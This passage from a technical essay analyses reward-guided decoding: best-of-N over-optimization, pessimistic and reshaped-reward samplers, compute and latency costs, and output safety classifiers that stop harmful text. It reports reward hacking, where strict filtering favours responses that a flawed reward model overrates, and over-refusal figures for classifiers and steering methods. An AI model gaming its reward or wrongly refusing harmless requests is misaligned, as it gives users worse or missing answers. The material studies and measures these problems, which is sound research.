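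A larger $N$ also makes it more likely that the candidates include a good response. To weigh the two effects, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a better distribution of responses, whose coefficient is $C$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, best-of-N's average true reward falls short of that distribution's by at most about

$$R\,\frac{C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second increases. For any large $N$, there are cases in which best-of-N loses about as much as the second term, so that term is not just a weakness of the proof.

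With the best choice of $N$, best-of-N guarantees a loss at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee a loss much smaller than $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold therefore lowers the best achievable bound tenfold, but lowers the bound for best-of-N only about 4.6-fold.

Best-of-N does better when the largest ratio between the two distributions is also small. It then comes close to the best achievable loss if $N$ is a little larger than that ratio. For example, if the base model answers a right-or-wrong question correctly 20% of the time, restricting it to correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so the average and maximum ratios are both 5. With graded preferences, a few excellent but unlikely responses can make the maximum far larger than the average.

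All of this assumes that the base model is reasonably likely to produce good responses and that the reward model is accurate on average over the base model's text. How well these assumptions hold can vary between prompts, so the best $N$ for one prompt may be too large for another.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

In best-of-N, one setting controls both how many responses the decoder draws and how strongly it favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in InferenceTimePessimism. Their sampler replaces the usual KL penalty with one based on $C(\pi)$ itself. Because $C(\pi)$ limits how wrong the reward model can be, the penalty allows for the possibility that high scores are mistakes. The ideal output distribution is

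$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. The decoder works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the average weight of these responses is 1.
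3. Go through a set of $N$ draws in order, accepting each with probability $\max\big(0, (\hat r - \lambda)/(R - \lambda)\big)$. Return the first one accepted.
4. If all $N$ fail, return one more draw without checking it.

In the 1% example with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.56. The decoder rejects every response that scores below 0.56, accepts one that scores 0.78 with probability 0.5, and always accepts one that scores 1. It needs 4.4 draws on average, and the responses it returns have an average true reward of 0.82. It returns a bad response 4.4% of the time. Increasing $N$ doesn't raise this share, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raises it to 36%.

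For a fixed $\beta$ and enough draws, the loss is at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \varepsilon^2/\beta$. Setting $\beta$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ lowers this bound to the best achievable rate. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$ for a real prompt, so developers have to tune $\beta$ on examples with known answers. True performance can still decline somewhat as $N$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level.

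Sampling also takes less computation than it does with the exponential target. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio to the base model is at most 11, compared with up to about 22,000 for the exponential target.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to an unfiltered Phi-3-Mini, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the pessimistic sampler:

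| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no filtering and the pessimistic sampler didn't. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ for each combination and kept best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. They point out that, under their theory, a well-tuned best-of-N is already near-optimal for right-or-wrong questions. The sampler's theoretical advantage should be larger for graded preferences, which these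 three tests don't measure.

### Stopping at the turning point

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, keeps the existing selection method and looks for the strength at which true reward stops rising:

1. Collect responses and score each with the reward model and with a trusted source, such as a larger reward model that is too expensive to run on every request.
2. Replace each reward-model score with its rank $u$, between 0 and 1.
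3. Estimate how the average true reward changes as selection becomes stricter. For best-of-N, the slope is zero when

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

4. Solve for $N$ numerically and round it to a whole number.

In the 1% example, the solution is N ≈ 9.5, and best-of-9 and best-of-10 both reach the maximum of 0.82. For soft best-of-N, the method tunes the temperature. At the turning point, the true reward and the rank have zero covariance among the selected responses, so a higher score no longer predicts a better response.

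Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that, as selection becomes stricter, average true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows true reward to keep rising. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the only good responses have scores between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 98th and 99th. Best-of-N then returns a good response 21% of the time at $N = 1$, 7% at $N = 6$ and 25% at $N = 69$, and the chance falls towards zero after that. The theorem holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. If it changes direction more often, HedgeTune's equation can have several solutions, and some may be low points in average true reward.

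In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward model misleading only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In the tests with trained reward models, tuning also found the peak where one existed. Where the reward model was misleading from the start, it was best not to filter.

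HedgeTune's main requirement is a sample of true rewards that includes the rare mistakes. In the 1% example, a sample of 100 responses contains no bad ones 37% of the time, and the calibration would then select the largest possible $N$. The sample must also come from prompts like those users will send. Even then, a single tuned $N$ can be too large for some of those prompts.

### Tempering the base model and pooling scorers

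HedgeTune can only make a decoder rely on its reward model more or less. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (the acronym stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool) also adjusts how much the decoder relies on the base model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, \exp\big(w\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here $w$ replaces $1/\beta$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary target. A larger $\alpha$ favours responses that are likely under the base model. If one response is ten times as likely as another, $\alpha = 1.5$ adds 1.15 to its lead in the exponent. This can offset an inflated score on an improbable response, but it doesn't help when the overrated response is as likely as the good ones.

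The method can also combine several weighted scorers, which may be reward models or other language models whose log-probabilities serve as scores. The decoder draws candidates from the base model, adds $(\alpha - 1)\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ to the weighted scores for each one, and chooses among them by soft best-of-N. Weights can be negative, so a scorer that is reliably wrong is still useful. In the experiments, the weights were adjusted step by step on 200 questions with known answers to increase the share of correct selections.

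One experiment paired a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy the researchers could control. On 4,041 science questions not used for calibration, the base model alone was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. The calibrated combination generally did better than either model alone. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the combination gave its scores a negative weight, so a high score counted against an answer.

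In the other experiment, four small language models scored each other's answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates. "Equal weights" pools all four models without calibration. Both pooled columns show the accuracy from selecting the top-scoring candidate.

| Base model | Unfiltered | Best of the best-of-N baselines | Equal weights | Calibrated weights |
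|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Calibration matters more than pooling here, since equal weights did worse than the strongest best-of-N baseline for all four base models, though only slightly for Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-3.5-mini, a scorer in every row, was 81.5% accurate on its own. Using it directly would have given more correct answers than any pool with a weaker base model.

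Pooling also helps less when the scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose each scorer alone picks the better of two answers 84% of the time, and the scores are normally distributed. Under the paper's formula, four scorers with independent errors reach 98%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four reach 90%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons may well have strongly correlated errors.

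SLOP therefore needs checkable answers and scorers that fail in different ways. The paper's experiments cover only question answering and mathematics, and it leaves safety to later work. Its results don't show that 200 examples would be enough to calibrate for something as varied as human preferences.

### Reshaping the reward before decoding

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no true-reward labels. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and another then responds. The reward provider chooses a reward function with values between 0 and a limit $B$ to maximize the average user reward. The decoder then follows the target distribution for that function.

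The best choice gives $B$ to every response whose user reward is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold must equal the average user reward that results from using it. In the earlier example of a slanted and a neutral political answer, with user rewards of 1 and 2, setting $B = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ gives an average user reward of 1.69. The threshold is then also 1.69, which lies between the two rewards as required.

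In practice, the method works as follows:

1. Sample 10 responses to each prompt from the base model and score them.
2. Estimate the threshold $m(x)$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
3. Replace each reward $r$ with $B\,\sigma\big(a(r - m(x))\big)$, where $a$ sets how sharply the reward rises around the threshold.
4. Use the new reward in an existing decoding method.

The smooth curve prevents tiny differences near the threshold from switching the reward between 0 and $B$. The limit on the reward protects against extreme behaviour, because no response can become more than $\exp(B/\beta)$ times as likely under the resulting target as under the base model.

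Using a threshold, however, assumes that the learned reward matches the user's real preference. In the 1% example, the bad responses score above any threshold, so they would receive nearly the full reward, like the best ordinary responses. The limit $B$ protects against reward hacking, while the threshold makes the best use of the change $B$ allows.

Wang and colleagues added reward reshaping to ARGS and Controlled Decoding. With ARGS, average reward rose by 0.10 to 0.32 across four combinations of model and dataset. With Controlled Decoding on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3.09 to 3.23 in one test and from 3.10 to 3.37 in another. They left out Controlled Decoding on Llama because it didn't improve on the base model even with the original reward. Simply capping the reward did worse than reshaping it. In one Controlled Decoding test, capping lowered the average reward to 2.96, close to the base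 model's 2.95.

The reward model that guided decoding also produced these averages. As a check, GPT-4 compared the reshaped responses with those from the original methods and judged them better or equal in 66.8% of comparisons on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking doesn't explain the improvement. But the 66.8% again includes ties, so the reshaped responses won more often than they lost only if fewer than about a third of the comparisons were ties.

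### What else strict filtering removes

Strict filtering can make responses worse as a group even when each one is good. In the earlier example, four possible responses have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rarest has the highest reward. Two users with the same prompt get identical responses 37% of the time without filtering, 32% with best-of-4 and 93% with best-of-64. Mild filtering slightly increases variety because it makes the most common response less dominant, but strict filtering nearly eliminates variety. This may be harmless for a factual question, but nearly everyone asking for story ideas or political arguments would get the same text.

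Published diversity scores often don't measure this loss. Wang and colleagues, like the ARGS researchers before them, score diversity by how little a response repeats its own phrases. That score can remain high even if every user receives the same response.

Strong steering can also damage the text itself. Lin and Zhang tested SEA, which uses the reward model's gradients to change the scores of all tokens directly, and report that it often produced incoherent text. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SEA reduced successful attacks from 54% to 42% but also lowered the helpfulness rating from 8.03 to 7.34. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 30.7%.

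A filter may also reject harmless answers because they resemble harmful ones. On XSTest's harmless questions, SEA raised the smaller model's refusal rate from 1.6% to 3.2%. GGRO refused a question about Minnie Mouse's home address that best-of-64 answered. With the larger model, though, every method Lin and Zhang tested refused fewer of the questions overall than the unsteered model, which refused 6%. XSTest measures how often a model refuses unusual questions, but not whether filtering removes unusual answers. Remedies for reward hacking could remove more of those answers. SLOP with $\alpha$ above 1 favours conventional phrasing, and the pessimistic sampler rejects any response it checks that scores below $\lambda$, even if the score is mistakenly low.

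A reward model can also be accurate about the average person and still serve many people badly. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a short answer and 20% a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the short answer higher by $\log 4$, about 1.39. If the base model writes both equally often, the target gives the detailed answer 20% of the time at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.4% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$. Best-of-10 returns it about 0.1% of the time. That rate would be the same if the majority were only 51%, because best-of-10 uses only the order of the scores. Even at $\beta = 1$, whether a user gets the detailed answer doesn't depend on whether they want it. More accurate training on the pooled comparisons wouldn't change this, but separate reward models for different users could.

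### When the judge shares the filter's mistakes

In the 1% example, the filtering reward model's own scores would rise steadily up to best-of-256. A second judge may not reveal the problem either. Suppose it scores ordinary responses correctly but gives the top score to half of the bad ones. It would rate best-of-256 at 0.54 on average and unfiltered responses at 0.50, a small improvement, even though the true average had fallen from 0.50 to 0.08.

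Judges can make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same comparisons, come from the same model family or have similar preferences. Lambert mentions length bias as a problem in RLHF. If the filter and the judge both favor long answers, padding will raise both scores. Such effects can be large, as when nearly all of CARDS's improvement on a Mistral model disappeared under a second reward model. Wang and colleagues also used one reward model to guide decoding and another to score the results. This is a better test than using a single model for both, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

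Khalaf and colleagues' experiments used AlpacaRM's scores as the "true" rewards, in place of human judgement. AlpacaRM is itself a reward model trained on human preferences, so it has the same limitation. The experiments show how a filter drifts away from the preferences it was trained to imitate, but they can't reveal mistakes in AlpacaRM.

Where answers are right or wrong, an independent test is simple. Lin and Zhang, like Huang and colleagues, could detect the decline because they checked answers against known solutions. For preferences, the nearest equivalent is a blind comparison of filtered and unfiltered responses, shown in random order to people who did not label the training data. The prompts should differ from those used for tuning, and the raters need to check facts where the prompt calls for it, since a confident tone can wrongly raise people's ratings just as it can raise a reward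 model's scores.

The test should cover several selection strengths, including some stricter than the developer plans to use. Testing only $N = 64$ can show an improvement over the unfiltered model without revealing that less strict filtering works much better. In the 1% example, best-of-64 has an average true reward of 0.52, while best-of-10 has 0.82.

It also helps to read the highest-scoring responses, because selection concentrates the mistakes there. In the 1% example, a reviewer who read 20 of 1,000 responses at random would have an 18% chance of seeing a bad one, whereas about 10 of the 20 highest-scoring responses would be bad.

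## What filtering costs and where it is used

Stricter filtering also takes more computation, because the decoder generates and scores more text that it then discards. Researchers usually measure this computation in calls, or runs of a model. Each token the base model generates takes one call, even if the token is later discarded, and each text the reward model scores takes one call to that model. Generating 20 responses takes 20 times as many base-model calls as generating one, but if a server generates them in parallel, the user's wait may hardly change. Methods in which each step depends on the last, such as VGB with its roughly $H^2$ steps, can't shorten the wait this way.

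### Counting the calls

Li and colleagues counted the calls for several methods on HH-RLHF prompts. The base model was llama-7b, with responses of up to 128 tokens. One of the methods, TreeBoN (2024), is a version of best-of-N that branches from high-scoring partial responses. Calls are averages per response:

| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
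| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Whole-response rejection | 2,554 | 20 | 224 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

Best-of-20 generates 20 responses of 128 tokens, which takes 2,560 base-model calls, and discards 95% of the text. ARGS keeps every token it chooses but scores 40 candidates at each of 128 positions, which takes 5,120 reward-model calls. Li and colleagues assume these calls take about as much compute as the base model's, because the reward model is typically a fine-tuned language model.

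ARGS makes twice as many calls as best-of-20 in about the same time. Its calls average 27 milliseconds, compared with 55 for best-of-20, probably because the decoder can score the 40 candidates for one position together. The comparison also depends on the settings. Best-of-10 would take about half as long as best-of-20, and ARGS would be much faster with 10 candidates per position.

CARDS avoids both extremes by scoring text only at the end of each segment and discarding one segment at a time. It still makes 833 base-model calls to produce at most 128 tokens, so it discards about 85% of what it generates.

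Li and colleagues say CARDS takes approximately 70% less time. That figure applies to comparisons with methods that generate whole responses (68% less time than best-of-20 and 66% less than whole-response rejection), and the saving over ARGS is similar. CARDS takes 21% less time than TreeBoN, which also works on partial responses, but makes only 3% fewer calls, so most of that saving must come from something other than the number of calls.

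The comparison leaves out the unfiltered model, which would take about 7 seconds to write 128 tokens at 55 milliseconds per call. CARDS takes 45 seconds, so it is fast only compared with other filters. Tests of reward-shifted speculative sampling found nearly the same gap between the two on Llama-3-8B.

Timings from different papers are hard to compare because the number of candidates, the hardware, the software and the size of the reward model can all change the result. ARGS took 143 seconds per response in Li and colleagues' test and 8 seconds in the GenARM tests. Wang and colleagues report an average of 14 seconds with newer models of 8 billion parameters. When Li and colleagues used a reward model with 3 billion parameters, ARGS took 80 seconds and CARDS took 28.

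### Batches wait for the slowest request

A busy server processes many requests in one batch. The GPU must read the model's weights from memory at every step, and if it has spare computing power, applying them to 64 requests takes little longer than applying them to one. Batching works best when all the requests need the same operation at the same time.

Segments of unequal length can leave part of a batch idle. Suppose four requests have segments of 10, 14, 17 and 31 tokens, and the server scores all four together. The first request finishes after 10 steps and waits another 21. Over the 31 steps, the batch could produce 124 tokens but produces only 72, leaving 42% of its capacity idle. If every segment had 15 tokens, all four requests would reach the reward model at the same time.

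This is the main argument for the fixed segments of STARS. The STARS tests described earlier didn't include CARDS, but another version of the paper by Quamar and colleagues compares the two directly. They ran batches of 64 requests, with 256 new tokens each, on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. The base model and the reward model shared that GPU and took turns. Throughput counts only accepted tokens:

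| Method | Tokens per second | Tokens discarded per rejection | Win rate against unfiltered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 210 | – | 50.0 |
| STARS, 30-token segments | 195 | 30 | 50.8 |
| STARS, 15-token segments | 185 | 15 | 51.2 |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 | 51.5 |

STARS with 15-token segments ran 12% slower than decoding without filtering, and CARDS ran 43% slower. At these speeds, the whole batch would take about 78 seconds without filtering, 89 with STARS and 136 with CARDS.

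STARS probably slowed generation only a little because it rarely rejected anything. If the GPU can generate 210 tokens per second and STARS accepted 185, it discarded at most about 12% of its tokens, even if scoring took no time. CARDS discarded about 85% in Li and colleagues' test. The win rates also suggest very mild filtering, since 51.2% is too close to 50% to show an improvement on 300 prompts. In a separate comparison by Quamar and colleagues, responses from llama-7b were at least as good as unfiltered ones 60.2% of the time with STARS and 64.5% with CARDS. At a setting that improves responses this much, STARS could accept well under 185 tokens per second.

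There is a different reason to doubt the CARDS result. Li and colleagues suggest limiting segments to about 32 tokens, so one rejection shouldn't discard 45 tokens. Quamar and colleagues may have run CARDS without that limit, which would make the slowest request in each batch even slower.

Better scheduling could also reduce the waiting. A second GPU could score finished segments while the first continues with the others. Li and colleagues suggest iteration-level batching, which removes a response from the batch as soon as it ends, though they warn that it may make memory use unstable. They already sort prompts by length to reduce the padding that a server adds to make short prompts match the longest one in the batch.

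### What rejection does to stored computation

A language model's stored results for each token don't depend on later tokens, so when the decoder rejects a segment, it can delete that segment's results and keep those for the prompt and the accepted text. For the next attempt, the model only has to process the new tokens.

Changing earlier text requires more computation. If a rewriter changes one word in the first sentence, the stored results for everything after that word are out of date, and the model has to process that text again. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process existing text in a single pass. Models trained to signal a deletion avoid this reprocessing by leaving the deleted passage in the context, where it continues to take up memory.

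Some models have recurrent layers, which update a single fixed-size state instead of storing results for each token. A decoder can't remove a rejected segment from this state, so it has to save a copy before each segment and restore it after a rejection.

A one-directional reward model can also reuse its stored results if it splits text into the same tokens as the base model. If the tokenisers differ, the two models have to exchange plain text, and adding one token may change how the reward model splits the words before it.

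### When the reader can see the text

Chat products usually display a response as the model writes it. A filter can delay this, because the product shouldn't show text that the decoder may still remove.

ARGS can show each token as soon as it has chosen it, and CARDS and STARS can show each segment once they accept it. Best-of-N can't show any text until it has completed and scored every candidate. In Li and colleagues' llama-7b test, the first text would appear after about 1 second with ARGS and 141 seconds with best-of-20. If CARDS splits a response into 5 to 10 segments that take equal time, its first segment would appear after 5 to 9 seconds.

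Backtracking makes it harder to show text as it is generated, because accepted text isn't final. VGB can return to the first token at any point, so a product that uses it can't safely show anything until the walk ends. A product could display text early and erase it after a correction, but the user might already have read it.

Microsoft's Azure service, which hosts OpenAI's models, by default holds text in a buffer, runs a content filter on it, and then releases or blocks it, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes the output as slow and arriving in big chunks. Microsoft also announced an asynchronous option, which returns text immediately and filters it in parallel. This removes most of the delay, but readers may see text before the filter flags it.

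### Access to the model

Many commercial interfaces return text without the model's next-token probabilities, or give probabilities for only a few tokens. This rules out many of the methods for anyone who doesn't run the model themselves:

| What the decoder needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Finished responses only | Best-of-N, whole-response rejection, Aligner |
| New text from any chosen prefix | STARS, AdaSearch, RSD, Stream Aligner |
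| Next-token probabilities | ARGS, reward-augmented decoding, GenARM, CARDS, VGB, GSI |
| The model's internal states | MARA |
| Permission to retrain the model | Reset tokens, deletion signals |

CARDS is in the third group only because it uses entropy to find segment boundaries, and calculating the exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The variant that ends segments at full stops would need only text. Methods in the second group work through an interface that lets the caller supply the beginning of a response, but each rejection may require another paid request.

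*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Bai, Liu and colleagues, classifies decoding strategies as external controls that work on proprietary models without access to their internals. That claim reliably holds only for the first two groups.

### Classifiers that watch the output

Developers of commercial models have access to all of this, but the systems they describe publicly mostly use classifiers that look for prohibited content rather than reward models that rank responses by quality.

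*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its classifiers were trained on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. One classifier checks the prompt. Another reads the response as it is generated and estimates, at each token, the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the output.

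The output classifier resembles a value function because it learns to predict a final label from every prefix. But the system stops at the first estimate above the threshold, so one brief error can end a harmless response. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far in the response, which penalises a false alarm even if later estimates are low.

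An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a public product. A later version, trained to detect content about chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. It added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of attempts to obtain prohibited information, compared with 14% without classifiers. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of requests.

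Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which evaluates the response together with the prompt. It first applies a linear probe, a weighted sum of the base model's internal activations, and runs a classifier that needs more compute only when the probe flags the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

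They compare four designs, with the computing overhead of the earlier one set to 100:

| Design | Relative overhead | Production requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050 |

If the earlier design added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final system adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the fall is smaller in their own comparison, which puts the earlier design at 0.073%. Two of the other designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the product without affecting users. It includes any requests that the system was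 right to refuse, so at most one request in 2,000 in that sample was wrongly refused.

The probe also treats unfinished text differently from the 2025 classifier. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening, and only one of them later becomes harmful. A classifier trained equally on every prefix learns to give that opening a one-half probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training loss towards the tokens where the probe assigns harm the highest probability, so it can rate the opening harmless without a penalty. They also average its output over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token doesn't trigger a stop. A system that can stop at any time only has to detect harm soon after it appears, whereas a decoder that chooses between openings has to predict where each will lead.

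Open models can use similar classifiers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes one with 0.8 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Its predecessor processed the whole exchange and then generated a label, which would take too much computation to repeat at every token. The new version adds a small output layer that classifies every prefix in a single run. Its 18 recurrent layers keep a fixed-size state, which is an advantage here because a guard that only stops the output never has to return to an earlier point in the text.

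### Stopping without trying again

A system that halts the output does not draw another response after rejecting one. Rejection sampling shifts the probability of rejected responses to acceptable ones, while halting shifts it to refusals. Halting also uses a predictable amount of compute, because the system never generates more than one response.

Halting is also safer than redrawing when the classifier makes mistakes, because each new draw gives it another chance to miss a harmful response. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request harmfully 99% of the time, and the classifier misses 5% of harmful responses but passes every harmless one. With halting, the user receives a harmful response about 5% of the time. Redrawing until a response passes takes about 17 draws on average, and the user receives a harmful response about 83% of the time.

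A user whose harmless request triggers the classifier gets no answer, a problem that Anthropic's more recent products partly address by turning to a second model. *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for developers, lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The developer can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. In a post about biology safeguards, Anthropic explains that when a classifier detects a prohibited request to Fable 5, or a harmful output from it, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

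Switching to a second model is a form of replacement, but no reward model compares the two models' answers. The switch also loses stored computation, because the second model has to process the prompt from the beginning. On a support page about Opus 5, Anthropic offers a credit to cover that cost and explains that its apps switch models automatically, while developers who use the programming interface have to turn the feature on.

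None of these accounts describes a product that uses a reward model to reject and redraw tokens or segments. No developer appears to have reported doing this, although one could do it without disclosing it. Cunningham and colleagues describe building classifier signals directly into sampling as future work, which suggests that their system did not do this in January 2026. The closest documented practice is in guardrail software, which checks a model's inputs and outputs against a policy. Bai and colleagues note that this software can block content that breaks the policy, remove the offending part, or regenerate the content.
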